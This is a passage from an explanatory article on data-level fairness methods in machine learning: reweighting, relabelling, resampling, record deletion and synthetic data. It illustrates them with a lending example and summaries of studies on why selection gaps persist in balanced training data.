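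Relabelling and preferential sampling generally gave better combinations of accuracy and equality than reweighting and uniform sampling, probably because they concentrate their changes on people near the border, where a prediction is easiest to reverse. Changing the training data affected decision trees, which are sensitive to small differences in the data, more than steadier models such as naive Bayes. When Kamiran and Calders made a nearest-neighbour model steadier by using up to 19 neighbours instead of one, both its accuracy and the remaining gap increased.

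Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that insisting on accuracy is debatable when a biased process produced the recorded labels, but they see no alternative that avoids assumptions about whose labels are wrong.

Relabelling can also overcorrect. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015) reports experiments in which relabelling removed some of the discrimination, but often imprecisely, and at some selection rates put the other group at a disadvantage. The calculation that produced 15 changes for the lender guarantees equal base rates in the edited records, but it doesn't account for how many predictions will change as a result.

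### Who loses when reweighting narrows the gap

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated data in which every label is accurate, because labels in real data may be wrong. Its examples come mainly from medicine, where the model predicts who has a condition and the favourable outcome is being identified for care. A group's base rate is then the share of its members who have the condition.

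The researchers created 3,000 data sets for each of six combinations of group size and base rate. Each set had 10,000 people in two groups. One group made up either 20% or 50% of the people and had a base rate of about 7%, 10% or 13.5%. The other group's base rate was always about 10%. Three other features helped predict the condition but were unrelated to group membership. They trained models on 70% of the people, with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights, and tested them on the rest. All models received group membership as an input.

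When the base rates were equal, reweighting made almost no difference. It cut the selection gap from 3.8 to 1.7 percentage points when the first group had the lower base rate, and from 4.1 to 2.1 when that group had the higher one. These figures are for logistic regression. The overall pattern was similar for a second version of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network.

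Reweighting helped the group with the lower base rate. When that group was the minority, the share of its cases that the model missed fell by 11.2 percentage points. But reweighting harmed the group with the higher base rate, and the harm was greatest when that group was the minority. The share of its cases that the model missed then rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members.

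| Group with the higher base rate | Its base rate | Other group's base rate | Rise in share of cases missed | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of people | 13.5% | 10% | 6.1 points | 82 | −0.26 |
| 50% of people | 13.5% | 10% | 3.6 points | 48 | −0.16 |
| 50% of people | 10% | 7% | 5.3 points | 53 | −0.18 |
| 80% of people | 10% | 7% | 2.0 points | 20 | −0.07 |

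The last column explains why minorities lose more. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and for a logistic regression that includes group membership, reweighting changes every group member's log-odds by

log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's base rate.

The overall base rate is an average over everyone, so it is closer to the larger group's rate than to the smaller group's. If a minority makes up 20% of the population and has a base rate of 13.5%, and the majority's rate is 10%, the overall rate is 10.7%. The minority's log-odds fall by 0.26, which multiplies its odds by 0.77, while the majority's rise by less than 0.08. A member of the minority whose true risk is 55% now gets a score of about 48.5%, so the model no longer flags them. The formula is exact only for large samples and a logistic regression that describes the data correctly. For the other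 models, it is a guide to the direction of the change.

For the higher-risk minority, the difference between the groups' shares of missed cases shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority rather than finding more in the majority. Someone who looked only at fairness measures would see an improvement. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because it changed by less than 0.1 points for every model. Flagging fewer people with scores near 50% misses more cases but also raises fewer false alarms, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

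The decision tree was an exception to the apparent improvement. Before reweighting, it missed cases in the higher-risk minority and the majority at rates that differed by only 0.3 points. Reweighting reversed this difference and widened it to 4.3 points.

Ionescu and colleagues describe reweighting as an implicit way of enforcing demographic parity, but their figures look more like approximate equalised odds. In the case with the higher-risk minority, both groups had a true positive rate of about 62% and a false positive rate of about 3% after reweighting. With a 3.5-point difference in base rates, those rates produce a selection gap of about 2.1 points, which matches the gap that remained. As in the credit-rating example, reweighting mostly removed the extra difference that came from using group membership.

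The simulation is strong evidence that reweighting can harm a group when the labels are accurate, but labels in real data may not be. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. If it is more common in a minority and doctors record it accurately, reweighting will make the model miss more of the minority's cases. If doctors screen minority women less often, the recorded base rate may be too low, and reweighting would raise those women's scores and might correct the error. In the simulation, the features were unrelated to group membership and every model used a 50% cut-off. Ionescu and colleagues note that the effects may differ when a model doesn't receive group membership as an input and has to rely on proxies for it.

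### Weights that do produce equal selection rates

Kamiran and Calders's weights depend only on how many people have each combination of group and label. A developer who also uses the model's predictions can find weights that close the gap. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, ordinary training on data sampled at suitable rates produces the most accurate model that satisfies demographic parity.

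Zeng and colleagues' method, fair up- and down-sampling, starts from the cut-off that the most accurate such model would use for each group. If a group's cut-off is *c*, the developer samples its favourable labels in proportion to 1 − *c* and its unfavourable labels in proportion to *c*. Someone whose original score was *c* then has a score of 50% in the resampled data, so ordinary training with a 50% cut-off reproduces the separate cut-offs.

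The original lender, with its yes/no feature, shows how far from balance these rates can be. If its model is group-aware, the most accurate way to equalise approvals is to approve 38 people in each group, which means refusing 18 of the 56 people in A who have the feature. The cut-offs are then 86% in A and 14% in B. To produce them, the lender would count each bad repayer in A six times as heavily as a good one, and each good repayer in B six times as heavily as a bad one. Favourable labels would then make up 20% of the weighted training data in A and 72% in B.

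At these rates, good and bad repayers in A who have the feature carry equal weight. The model therefore rates good and bad repayment as equally likely for all 56 of them, so the lender has to choose 38 at random. Nobody in B would gain a loan, and the lender would be right about roughly 147 of the 200 applicants, compared with 160 before.

The theorem avoids such lotteries by assuming that scores vary continuously, so that almost nobody falls exactly on a cut-off. Zeng and colleagues show that the best rule may have to be partly random when features take only a few values. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible model for the resampled data, and that resampling changes only the sizes of the four combinations of group and label, not the features of the people in them. The developer also needs to know everyone's group during training.

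The right cut-offs aren't known in advance, so the developer has to search for them. The developer picks sampling rates, trains a model, measures its selection gap on the original training records and adjusts the rates, repeating this until the gap is close enough to the target. In a test on simulated data with 10,000 training records and a target gap of zero, the method left an average gap of 1.3 percentage points. Its accuracy was 72.2%, compared with a theoretical maximum of 72.7% with no gap.

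A second theorem covers models that need group membership for training but don't receive it when they make predictions. Such a model can be much less accurate than one with separate cut-offs for each group. For the lender with one yes/no feature, even a lottery gives the groups equal selection rates only if an applicant's chance of selection doesn't depend on the feature.

### Weights that recover the true labels

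Jiang and Nachum make a stronger claim for reweighting, arguing that if the labels are biased, the right weights can correct the error by making training on those labels equivalent to training on the unknown true labels.

Their method also trains the model repeatedly, starting with equal weights. If the model selects a group less often than it selects people overall, the algorithm raises the weights of that group's favourable labels, lowers those of its unfavourable ones, and trains the model again. For demographic parity, the method needs only the recorded labels and each person's group.

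The guarantee assumes that the true labels satisfy demographic parity and that the recorded labels are as close to them as the amount of bias allows, by a standard measure of distance between probabilities. Under this assumption, the bias multiplies the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for everyone in a group, so a weight can cancel it. The guarantee also requires enough data and a model flexible enough to represent the true pattern. Even then, the weighted data contain a slightly different mix of people from the original.

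The earlier case in which staff mislabelled half of B's good repayers doesn't meet this assumption. In B, 30 people with the feature would repay but 24 had favourable labels, while 30 people without it would repay but only 6 had favourable labels. To recover the true repayment rates, the lender would have to multiply the odds of a favourable label by 2.2 for people with the feature and by nearly 9 for people without it. A single pair of weights for B can't do both, so equal selection rates would not prove that the lender had recovered the true rates.

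Jiang and Nachum's clearest demonstration uses pictures of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training pictures to "2", then searched for weights for the training pictures that made the model predict "2" 10% of the time, the true rate. Accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures was 88.2% with ordinary training and 96.2% with the weights, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the true labels. The method works well here, but the researchers gave it the true rate. A lender that assumes groups repay at equal rates supplies the same kind of information without knowing whether it is correct.

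On the usual fairness data sets, nobody knows the true labels, so the experiments can test only whether the method equalises selection rates and how often the model disagrees with the recorded labels. In the Adult data, with groups defined by sex and race, the departure from demographic parity fell from 11.7 to 0.4 percentage points, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. Without access to group membership, the finished model did worse, with a departure of 3.3 points and an error rate of 17.4%. In the Crime data, the departure fell from 42.1 points to 1.1, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. That is a large loss of accuracy if the Crime labels are right, though some of the extra errors are corrections if the labels are biased in the way the theory assumes.

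The choice of weights should also depend on which group's labels are wrong. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies a model of labelling bias that affects only one group's labels. It finds that giving that group's favourable labels more weight, until they make up the same share as in the other group, can recover the most accurate model for the true labels. Requiring equal opportunity on the biased labels also works, but demographic parity and equalised odds do not.

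For the lender, this would mean giving B's good repayers a weight of 3.5, which raises B's weighted base rate to 60%, and leaving A's records unchanged. Kamiran and Calders's weights would instead set both groups' rates to 45%. If A's labels are correct and the groups repay equally often, lowering A's rate introduces an error into accurate records. If both groups' labels are correct, both sets of weights misrepresent how often B repays. Before choosing any weights, the lender should use the bank-statement check described earlier to help tell these cases apart.

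## Does collecting, deleting or generating records close it?

Relabelling and reweighting work with the records a developer already has. A developer can also collect more records, delete some or generate artificial ones. These methods fix different faults in the data, but none of them changes how often members of a group actually repay their loans.

### What more records can fix

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a model's error rate in each group into three parts. To define them, suppose we train the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size, and take the models' majority vote for each person.

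- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available features would make.
- Bias, in this statistical sense, is the extra error that arises when the majority vote differs from the best possible prediction, usually because the model is too simple.
- Variance is the extra error that arises when a single model, trained on one sample, departs from the majority vote.

The difference between two groups' error rates is then

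difference in error = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance.

For yes/no predictions, the noise and variance terms are weighted, because when the majority vote is wrong, a model that departs from it is right. More records reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new features reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between the groups, equalising their error rates requires either more information or a model with more bias or variance than the best possible one.

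Variance can also widen the selection gap. Suppose the lender trains a group-aware model with plenty of records from group A but only five from people in B who have the feature. About 63% of people in B with the feature repay, but there is a 26% chance that most of those five did not. The model would then refuse everyone in B, and the gap would be 56 points instead of 18. With 101 such records, the chance of this mistake is only about 0.3%, and adding more hardly matters. Even with a million records, the model approves 56 people in A and 38 in B, so the gap stays at 18 points.

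Chen and colleagues tested the effect of sample size on the Adult income data with a random forest that did not use sex. The model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women. It wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of the other men and 3.3% of the other women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the difference in missed high earners by 40%. To estimate what unlimited data would achieve, they fitted a curve to each group's errors:

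error = *a* × (number of records)^(−*b*) + *c*,

where *c* is the error that remains however many records there are. They estimated that the groups would still differ by about 4 points in missed high earners and 8 points in false positive rates. The second figure is no smaller than the difference the model already had.

The selection gap would shrink even less. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in Adult have high incomes, so the error rates above imply a selection gap of 17.4 points. If the model missed high-earning women no more often than high-earning men, the gap would still be 16.7 points.

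When noise is the problem, Chen and colleagues suggest finding the kinds of people for whom error rates differ most between groups and measuring something new about them. Among executives and managers in the Adult dataset, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations the figures were closer, at 54.3% and 46.1%, so more detailed categories of managerial jobs might help. But better features can widen the selection gap, which for the lender would reach 30 points with a perfect model.

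The strongest case for collecting more records comes from another experiment by Chen and colleagues, which predicted ratings from the text of book reviews. The average squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, and the results suggested that more reviews for the less represented gender could eliminate the difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that extra records are often enough to make a model fairer. That seems too optimistic as a general rule, given their own estimates for Adult. Ceccon and colleagues also found that deleting a disadvantaged group's records seldom widened the gap in true positive rates. In addition, Chen and colleagues don't address label bias, which more records labelled in the same way would not correct.

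### Estimating the effect of one record

A developer who wants to delete records must first decide which ones. Retraining the model without each record in turn would be too slow for most data sets. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the effect of each deletion from a single trained model:

1. Calculate the record's gradient, which measures how strongly it pulls the model's parameters in each direction. In a fully trained model, the pulls of all the records cancel out.
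2. Estimate how far the parameters would shift without that pull. This depends on the Hessian, a matrix that measures how sharply the model's average loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values.
3. Multiply the shift by the rate at which the disparity measure changes with the parameters.

Together, these steps give

change in disparity ≈ (1/*n*) × (gradient of disparity)ᵀ × (Hessian)⁻¹ × (gradient of the record's loss),

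where *n* is the number of records. To estimate the effect of relabelling a record, the developer replaces the last term with the record's gradient under the old label minus its gradient under the new one.

The lender can check the estimate by hand. Its model gives applicants with the feature a score of 72/94, or 76.6%. The formula predicts that deleting one good repayer with the feature would lower this score by 0.249 percentage points, and the actual drop is 0.252. Relabelling that person as a bad repayer would lower it by 1.06 percentage points, about four times as much.

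Neither change would alter any decision, because the score would still be far above the 50% cut-off. To push it below, the lender would have to delete 51 of the 72 good repayers with the feature, and the model would then refuse everyone. The formula can't predict this because it needs a measure that changes smoothly, and yes/no decisions change in jumps. In *On the Cause of Unfairness*, Yao and Liu (2023) therefore replace the selection gap with a smooth measure based on the model's scores.

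On the Compas reoffending data, their estimates closely tracked the changes they found by retraining. They also relabelled the most influential records and retrained the model, which reduced the selection gap substantially on real data but not on artificial data with clean labels. Relabelling worked better on the artificial data after they added errors to its labels. This suggests that wrong labels cause part of the gap in the real data, but doesn't prove it, since changing correct labels can also narrow a gap. Yao and Liu warn that deleting records from a small data set can badly damage the model.

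Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, tested whether the records that most influence a model's calibration are the ones with wrong labels. They flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels at random, then ranked the records by estimated influence. Among the top 50 records, their method was 10% to 40% better at finding flipped labels than alternatives such as picking the records the model fitted worst. In another test, with 20% of the labels wrong, they automatically flipped the labels of the most influential fifth of the records and trained the model a little more. Calibration improved in every group, and the smallest group improved the most.

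These results don't carry over directly to the selection gap. Calibration compares scores with labels, so a wrong label tends to stand out if the test labels are correct. The selection gap doesn't depend on labels, so a record can be influential merely because it is informative. For the lender, deleting good repayers with the feature would narrow the difference in average scores most, even though their labels are all correct. Someone should therefore check the flagged records before changing them, which is how Adebayo and colleagues expect developers to use the ranking.

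### How much of the gap deletion removes

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, use influence to lower the weights of records whose removal would benefit the disadvantaged group more than the other group. A weight can fall to zero if necessary, which amounts to deleting the record. The reductions are kept as small as possible while meeting targets for fairness and accuracy. The table gives their results for a small neural network.

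| Data and group attribute | Selection gap: original | After IFFair | Accuracy: original | After IFFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, age | 13.5 points | 4.0 points | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| Compas (reoffending), race | 16.0 points | 8.4 points | 62.0% | 61.7% |
| MEPS (health-care use), race | 11.6 points | 7.1 points | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| LSAC (law students), sex | 3.9 points | 2.9 points | 90.6% | 90.7% |
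| Adult (income), sex | 19.3 points | 17.3 points | 84.2% | 84.1% |
| Communities (crime), race | 43.2 points | 38.2 points | 81.0% | 79.5% |

The method reduced accuracy only slightly, but it left most of the gap in Adult and Communities, where base rates differ widely. The German data contain only 1,000 people, so the rise in accuracy there may be due to chance. A cruder method, which gives each combination of group and label the same total weight, left a gap of only 3.7 points in Compas but reduced accuracy to 59.2%. In Adult, it widened the gap to 20.2 points.

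Developers can also delete records without estimating their influence. *Trusting Fair Data* (Duong and Conrad, 2024) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate subsets of the data and keeps the best ones. The algorithm looked for subsets that kept as many records as possible while having similar base rates across groups. Every group had to remain in the data, because otherwise the algorithm could remove a difference by deleting the disadvantaged group entirely.

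The results depended on how much weight the algorithm gave to keeping records. With one setting, it kept 54% of the training records in both Adult and Compas, and reduced the largest difference in base rates from 17 points to 5 in Adult and from 21 points to 1 in Compas. With a setting that favoured keeping records, it kept 99% of Adult, but the difference was still 16 points.

Duong and Conrad then trained four kinds of model on the reduced data and tested them on unaltered records. The models ranked people about as well as before, but their selection gaps rarely improved, and in one case the gap became clearly larger. Duong and Conrad conclude that deleting records guarantees an improvement only in the training data.

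The lender would get the same result. It could equalise base rates with the fewest deletions by removing the records of 43 of the 60 good repayers in A, which would leave both groups at about 30%. If it chose those records at random, its group-blind model would still give people with the feature a score of about 63%, so it would approve the same 56 people in A and 38 in B as before.

### Generating applicants

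A developer can generate records in which group and label are independent:

1. Use the real records to estimate how features are distributed among people with each combination of group and label.
2. Draw a group at random for each synthetic person, then draw a label with the same odds in every group.
3. Draw features that are typical of that combination.

If the lender made 45% of each group's labels favourable in the synthetic records, a model trained on them would still approve everyone who has the feature. As with reweighting, the gap would vanish in the training data but stay at 18 points among real applicants, because synthetic records don't change who applies.

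Synthetic records can't make up for a shortage of real ones either, unless the generator draws on information from elsewhere. If the lender has only five real records of people in B with the feature, and three of those people happened to default, the generator will learn that most such people default. Even 10,000 generated records would only reproduce that chance pattern.

Yao and Liu altered real people's records instead of inventing new ones. They trained a generative network to turn the features of someone in one group into features typical of the other, then used their original model to predict a label for the altered record. Replacing the most influential records in this way usually narrowed the gap. But both the new features and the new label come from models trained on the original data, so any errors in those data can carry over. *FairSHAP* (Zhu, Bian and You, 2025) matches each person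 with a similar person in the other group who has the same label, and copies over the features that contribute most to unequal treatment. The labels don't change, so the groups keep their original base rates.

### Synthetic data that protect privacy

Organisations also generate synthetic data to avoid sharing real records. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the generated data. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any given output by at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. This factor is about 1.05 at ε = 0.05, which is strong protection, and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

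*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), a benchmark published in July, tested whether fairness methods still work on such data. Its main generator, AIM, selects small tables of counts, such as the number of women in each occupation, and adds random noise to them. It then estimates a full distribution that fits the noisy counts and draws synthetic records from it. The noise can distort small groups more than large ones, since an error of 10 people changes a count of 2,000 by 0.5% but a count of 20 by 50%.

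The researchers used Adult, Compas, census income data from Utah and an artificial data set. They generated synthetic training records at 12 privacy budgets, trained three kinds of model on them and tested the models on real people, repeating each experiment 20 times. They also applied three of the methods described earlier to the synthetic records before training:

| Method | Effect on the selection gap | Effect on accuracy |
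|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Reduced it on all four data sets | Moderate loss |
| Disparate impact remover | Little change, sometimes slightly worse | Little change, sometimes slightly worse |
| Learned fair representations | Often reduced it almost to zero | Large loss |

Reweighting was the most dependable of the three, though with a second generator it sometimes widened the difference in true positive rates. Learned fair representations occasionally removed one of the two labels from the Compas data, so a model couldn't be trained on it. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that the remover did badly because their standard preparation of the data didn't meet its requirements. A larger privacy budget made the models more accurate but barely changed how the methods compared.

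The benchmark also covered methods that constrain training or adjust the finished model's predictions. Across all the methods, the selection gap was 8.8 points smaller on average than in models trained on the same synthetic data without correction, and it shrank in 74% of comparisons. In 73% of comparisons, adjusting the predictions gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than changing the training data. One likely reason is that these adjustments act directly on the decisions, whereas changes to the data affect them only through the model.

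### Matching the method to the cause

| Cause of the gap | Collecting records | Deleting or relabelling records | Generating records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few records from one group | Can fix it | Deletion makes it worse | Adds no information without another source |
| Wrong labels | Repeats the errors if the labelling stays the same | Can fix it if someone checks the labels | Copies the errors |
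| A real difference in the outcome | Measures it more precisely | Can hide it in the training data | Can hide it in the training data |

Before paying for new records, a developer can test for the first cause by training the model on a quarter, half and all of the existing ones. If the gap is still shrinking at the full size, more records will probably help. If it has levelled off, the developer can try a more flexible model, then check a sample of the most influential records against a second source, such as the lender's bank statements. This sample will overstate how common errors are, so the developer also needs a random sample from each group to estimate how much of the difference in base rates is real.

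## Why can a gap remain when the training data are balanced?

In balanced data, the label is independent of group, but a model predicts from the features, which can still differ between groups. The lender's group-blind model used the same rule before and after reweighting, so its 18-point gap remained. The group-aware models that Ionescu and colleagues simulated kept about half of their gaps.

### What balancing leaves unchanged

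Reweighting changes how many people have each combination of group and label, but not what those people are like. If both groups have the base rate *p* in the balanced data, the identity from the lending example becomes

selection gap in balanced data = *p* × (difference in TPR) + (1 − *p*) × (difference in FPR).

If the model has the same error rates in both groups, as the lender's model did, the gap is zero in the balanced data but not among real applicants, whose base rates still differ. If the error rates differ, there is usually a gap even in the balanced data.

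*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of unequal error rates, which we can restate as a loan decision. Suppose there are 50 applicants in each of two groups, and half of each group would repay. The only feature is whether an applicant has a reference letter. Everyone in group A has one, but in group B only those who would repay do. Of the 75 people with a letter, 50 would repay, so the model gives them a score of 67% and everyone else a score of zero. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender approves all 50 people in A and 25 of the 50 in B, a gap of 50 percentage points. Kamiran and Calders's weights can't close the gap, because the data were balanced from the start and so every weight is 1.

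Schrouff and colleagues call this kind of balancing joint, because it covers group and label together. Some developers balance only one of the two, which can make the other less even. Suppose a quarter of all records have a favourable label, all of them from group A, and a third of the remaining records also come from A, so that A makes up half of the data. If the developer resamples so that half of the labels are favourable, A's share rises to two-thirds.

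### Four ways the data could arise

Whether joint balancing works depends on what causes what. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. Two things can be associated because one causes the other or because they share a cause. Schrouff and colleagues consider four causal graphs, and in all of them group and label share a hidden cause.

1. **The label causes the features.** A disease causes certain marks on an X-ray, for instance, while group affects only other parts of the image.
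2. **The features cause the label.** The text of a product review affects whether readers rate it as helpful.
3. **There is another hidden factor.** This is the first graph with an extra factor that is linked to both label and group and leaves its own traces in the features.
4. **The features are entangled.** Label and group both shape the same feature, as with the reference letter.

The main analysis covers risk invariance and accuracy, not selection rates. A model is risk-invariant if its average error stays the same when the link between group and label gets stronger or weaker. In the first graph, joint balancing makes the model both risk-invariant and as accurate as possible. In the second, the model is risk-invariant but less accurate than it could be. In the third and fourth, it is neither risk-invariant nor as accurate as possible.

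Schrouff and colleagues tested three of the graphs with pictures of handwritten digits. The model had to separate digits below 5 from the rest, and a strip of coloured noise at the top of each picture represented its group. In the original training data, 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones had a red strip. For the second graph, they used Amazon reviews and created two artificial groups by adding different endings to common words such as "the".

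They then tested the models on data in which group had no link to the label. To calculate their equalised-odds gap, they took the difference between the groups' average model outputs for each label, then averaged those differences.

| Task and training data | Equalised-odds gap | Accuracy | Accuracy in worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, original | 0.539 | 72% | 38% |
| Digits, jointly balanced | 0.018 | 88% | 84% |
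| Reviews, only labels balanced | 0.542 | 56% | 9% |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 0.060 | 58% | 40% |
| Digits with another hidden factor, jointly balanced | 0.094 | 65% | 56% |
| Digits with entangled colour, jointly balanced | 0.554 | 67% | 0% |

In the digit task with another hidden factor, that factor was whether a green cross appeared on the left or right of the picture. Balancing colour and label weakened the correlation between the cross's position and colour from −0.60 to −0.16, but the position still helped to predict the label. The model's accuracy fell from 77% on data like its training data to 65% on data where the position did not help to predict the label.

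In the entangled task, the strip was blue if the digit was high or the picture belonged to the blue group. Red strips therefore appeared in training only with low digits. A model that learns this shortcut will classify every picture with a red strip as low. This probably explains why the model got every picture in one subgroup wrong when the test included high digits with red strips.

The figure of 0.554 partly reflects this change between training and testing. The model was 90% accurate on pictures like those it was trained on, so its equalised-odds gap on them could be at most about 0.2. The reference letter example is clearer evidence that entangled features can produce a large gap in balanced data, because nothing changes between training and use.

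### When balancing gives equal selection rates

An appendix to the paper gives a condition for demographic parity. Suppose that we could isolate the features that bear on the label. Balancing makes those features independent of group if, in the original data, people with the same label have the same distribution of features in every group. Except in unusual cases, the condition is also necessary. The reason is that

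share of a group with given features, in balanced data = sum over the labels of (share with those features among group members with that label × overall share of that label).

Balancing makes the second term the same for every group, so only the first can differ.

The lender's yes/no feature meets this condition, since 80% of good repayers and 20% of bad ones have it in both groups. The reference letter doesn't, because bad repayers in A have one and bad repayers in B don't.

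The model must also ignore features that only reveal group membership. In balanced data, these features don't improve its predictions if, within each group, they are unrelated to both the label and the useful features. The green cross and the entangled colour both break this second condition. Even when both conditions hold, they guarantee little about a particular model, which may be trained on too few records, or use too crude a representation of the data, to learn the best rule. The appendix also doesn't cover developers who can't isolate the useful features, as is usual with images.

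The parity holds only in the balanced data. The simplest digit task is the paper's clearest success, with an equalised-odds gap of just 0.018. But in the original data, about 10% of pictures with a red strip had the high label, compared with 95% of those with a blue strip. A model that is 88% accurate in both groups would therefore predict "high" about 65 percentage points more often for blue pictures than for red ones. Balancing stopped the model from using colour, as intended, but it could not equalise the two colours' selection rates in the original pictures.

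### How balancing can create a difference

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balanced data are not always equivalent to a sample from a world in which group and label were never linked, though developers often treat them that way. When the features cause the label, balancing can link features to group even if they were unrelated before.

For example, suppose an employer trains a model on its own hiring decisions. In each group, 50 of 100 applicants were qualified, but the employer favoured group A:

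| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and hired | 40 | 28 |
| Qualified and rejected | 10 | 22 |
| Unqualified and hired | 20 | 2 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 30 | 48 |
| Qualified share, original data | 50% | 50% |
| Qualified share, balanced data | 44% | 59% |

The base rates are 60% and 30%, so the weights are the same as for the lender, and each of B's hires counts twice as much as each of A's. The employer hired almost no unqualified people from B, so the extra weight falls mostly on qualified people, and B now looks better qualified than A.

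Causal researchers call the hiring decision a collider because qualification and group both affect it. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation. After balancing, they found no sign of a link between group and label (p = 0.34), but a clear link between group and a feature that had been independent of group before balancing (p < 0.0001).

This is why penalising differences between the groups' predictions can do harm after balancing. A model that selects the employer's qualified applicants selects real applicants from both groups at the same rate, so a penalty calculated on the original records would not change it. In the balanced data, the same model has a gap of almost 16 points in B's favour, so a penalty would push it to rely less on qualifications, the only legitimate information it has.

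The results on Amazon reviews followed this pattern. With a strong enough penalty on the original data, accuracy stayed almost constant however strongly group and label were linked in the test data. On balanced data, a medium penalty made accuracy vary more, and the models were generally less accurate than those trained on the original data with a similar penalty.

For the digits, Schrouff and colleagues used a different penalty that compares only pictures with the same label. It made little difference in the simplest task, where balancing had already worked. It greatly improved accuracy for the worst subgroup in the entangled task, but reduced it to chance in the task with the green cross. The researchers suspect that the model came to rely on the cross alone. A developer who doesn't know which graph applies can't predict whether the penalty will help.

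### Blond hair in celebrity photographs

The groups in the digit and review tasks were artificial, so Schrouff and colleagues also compared real groups, women and men, using the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs. The model had to detect blond hair, which is recorded for about half of the women and 7% of the men. A perfect detector would therefore have a selection gap of about 43 points. Balancing was meant to equalise the model's errors between the two groups.

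Balancing the training data raised accuracy in the worst subgroup from 31% to 67% and roughly halved the equalised-odds gap, from 0.243 to 0.125. The researchers tested these models on balanced photographs, so the difference in base rates can't explain the remaining gap.

They then tried to rule out possible causes. One possibility was that the model had learned a poor general description of images, so they first trained it on ImageNet, a much larger collection. This raised accuracy but left the gap at 0.111, not clearly lower than before. Next, they trained on the original photographs with a penalty. They expected accuracy to settle at a reasonable level if the features were entangled, but to fall sharply in the worst subgroup if another hidden factor was involved. Accuracy in that subgroup fell to 15%.

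Schrouff and colleagues therefore suspect another hidden factor. This diagnosis is tentative because they had no causal graph and no single attribute in the data stood out as the cause. The factor might be a combination of several weak attributes, or something that nobody recorded. The penalised model treated men and women almost equally, with an equalised-odds gap of only 0.001, yet it misclassified most of one subgroup.

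### Content that nobody labelled

Hidden factors are especially common in photographs, which contain far more than their labels describe. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied two collections of pictures of people. COCO has labels for 80 kinds of object, and imSitu has a label for the activity in each picture, such as cooking. The researchers removed pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and women, then trained models to predict the labels but not gender.

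Their measure, leakage, is how accurately a second model can guess the gender of the person in a picture. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers trained the second model to guess first from the correct labels, then from the image model's outputs. Because the image models made mistakes, the researchers also added random errors to the correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as the outputs. The last column compares leakage from the outputs with leakage from these altered labels.

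| Data | Leakage from correct labels | Leakage from model outputs | Excess leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, original | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| Activities, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |
| Objects, original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| Objects, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |

Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels, some from the object model's outputs, and very little from the activity model's outputs. The excess did not shrink for either model.

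Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled content causes the gap. Suppose a collection has as many pictures of men cooking as of women cooking. Children often appear in cooking scenes, so the model learns to treat them as a sign of cooking, even though no label records them. If children appear with women more often across the whole collection, the model will predict cooking too often for women. Balancing the cooking label can't prevent this, and a developer can't balance how often children appear with men and with women without first labelling the children.

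They didn't test the example directly, but another result fits it. When they covered the people in the original pictures with black boxes, the second model could still guess gender correctly from the outputs about 63% of the time for activities and 64% for objects. With labels of the same accuracy, it would have guessed correctly 53% and 59% of the time. The surroundings therefore contained some information about gender beyond what the labels revealed.

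The size of the effect is less certain. The second model received yes/no labels in one case and the image model's raw scores for every label in the other. Raw scores contain more detail, which may account for part of the excess. Leakage also differs from a selection gap, because a pattern across many scores can reveal gender even if the model predicts each activity equally often for men and women.

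Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, a paper on measuring bias amplification, dispute leakage as a measure but support the explanation. They trained nine models on a balanced version of the activity data and found almost no excess leakage. They argue that leakage depends too much on the design of the second model, although Wang and colleagues had tried seven variants and got results between 68.5% and 71.0%. Leakage also mixes gender's effect on predicted activities with the reverse effect. Wang and Russakovsky's measure separates the two, as does Tokas and colleagues' own. By Tokas and colleagues' measure, all nine models amplified gender's effect on predicted activities.

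They also trained models to guess gender from a balanced version of the object pictures while hiding more and more of the person. The more of the person they hid, the more the models relied on the background, including skis and ski poles, which were not among the labelled objects. This is good evidence that unlabelled objects can reveal gender in balanced data, but it comes from models trained to guess gender.

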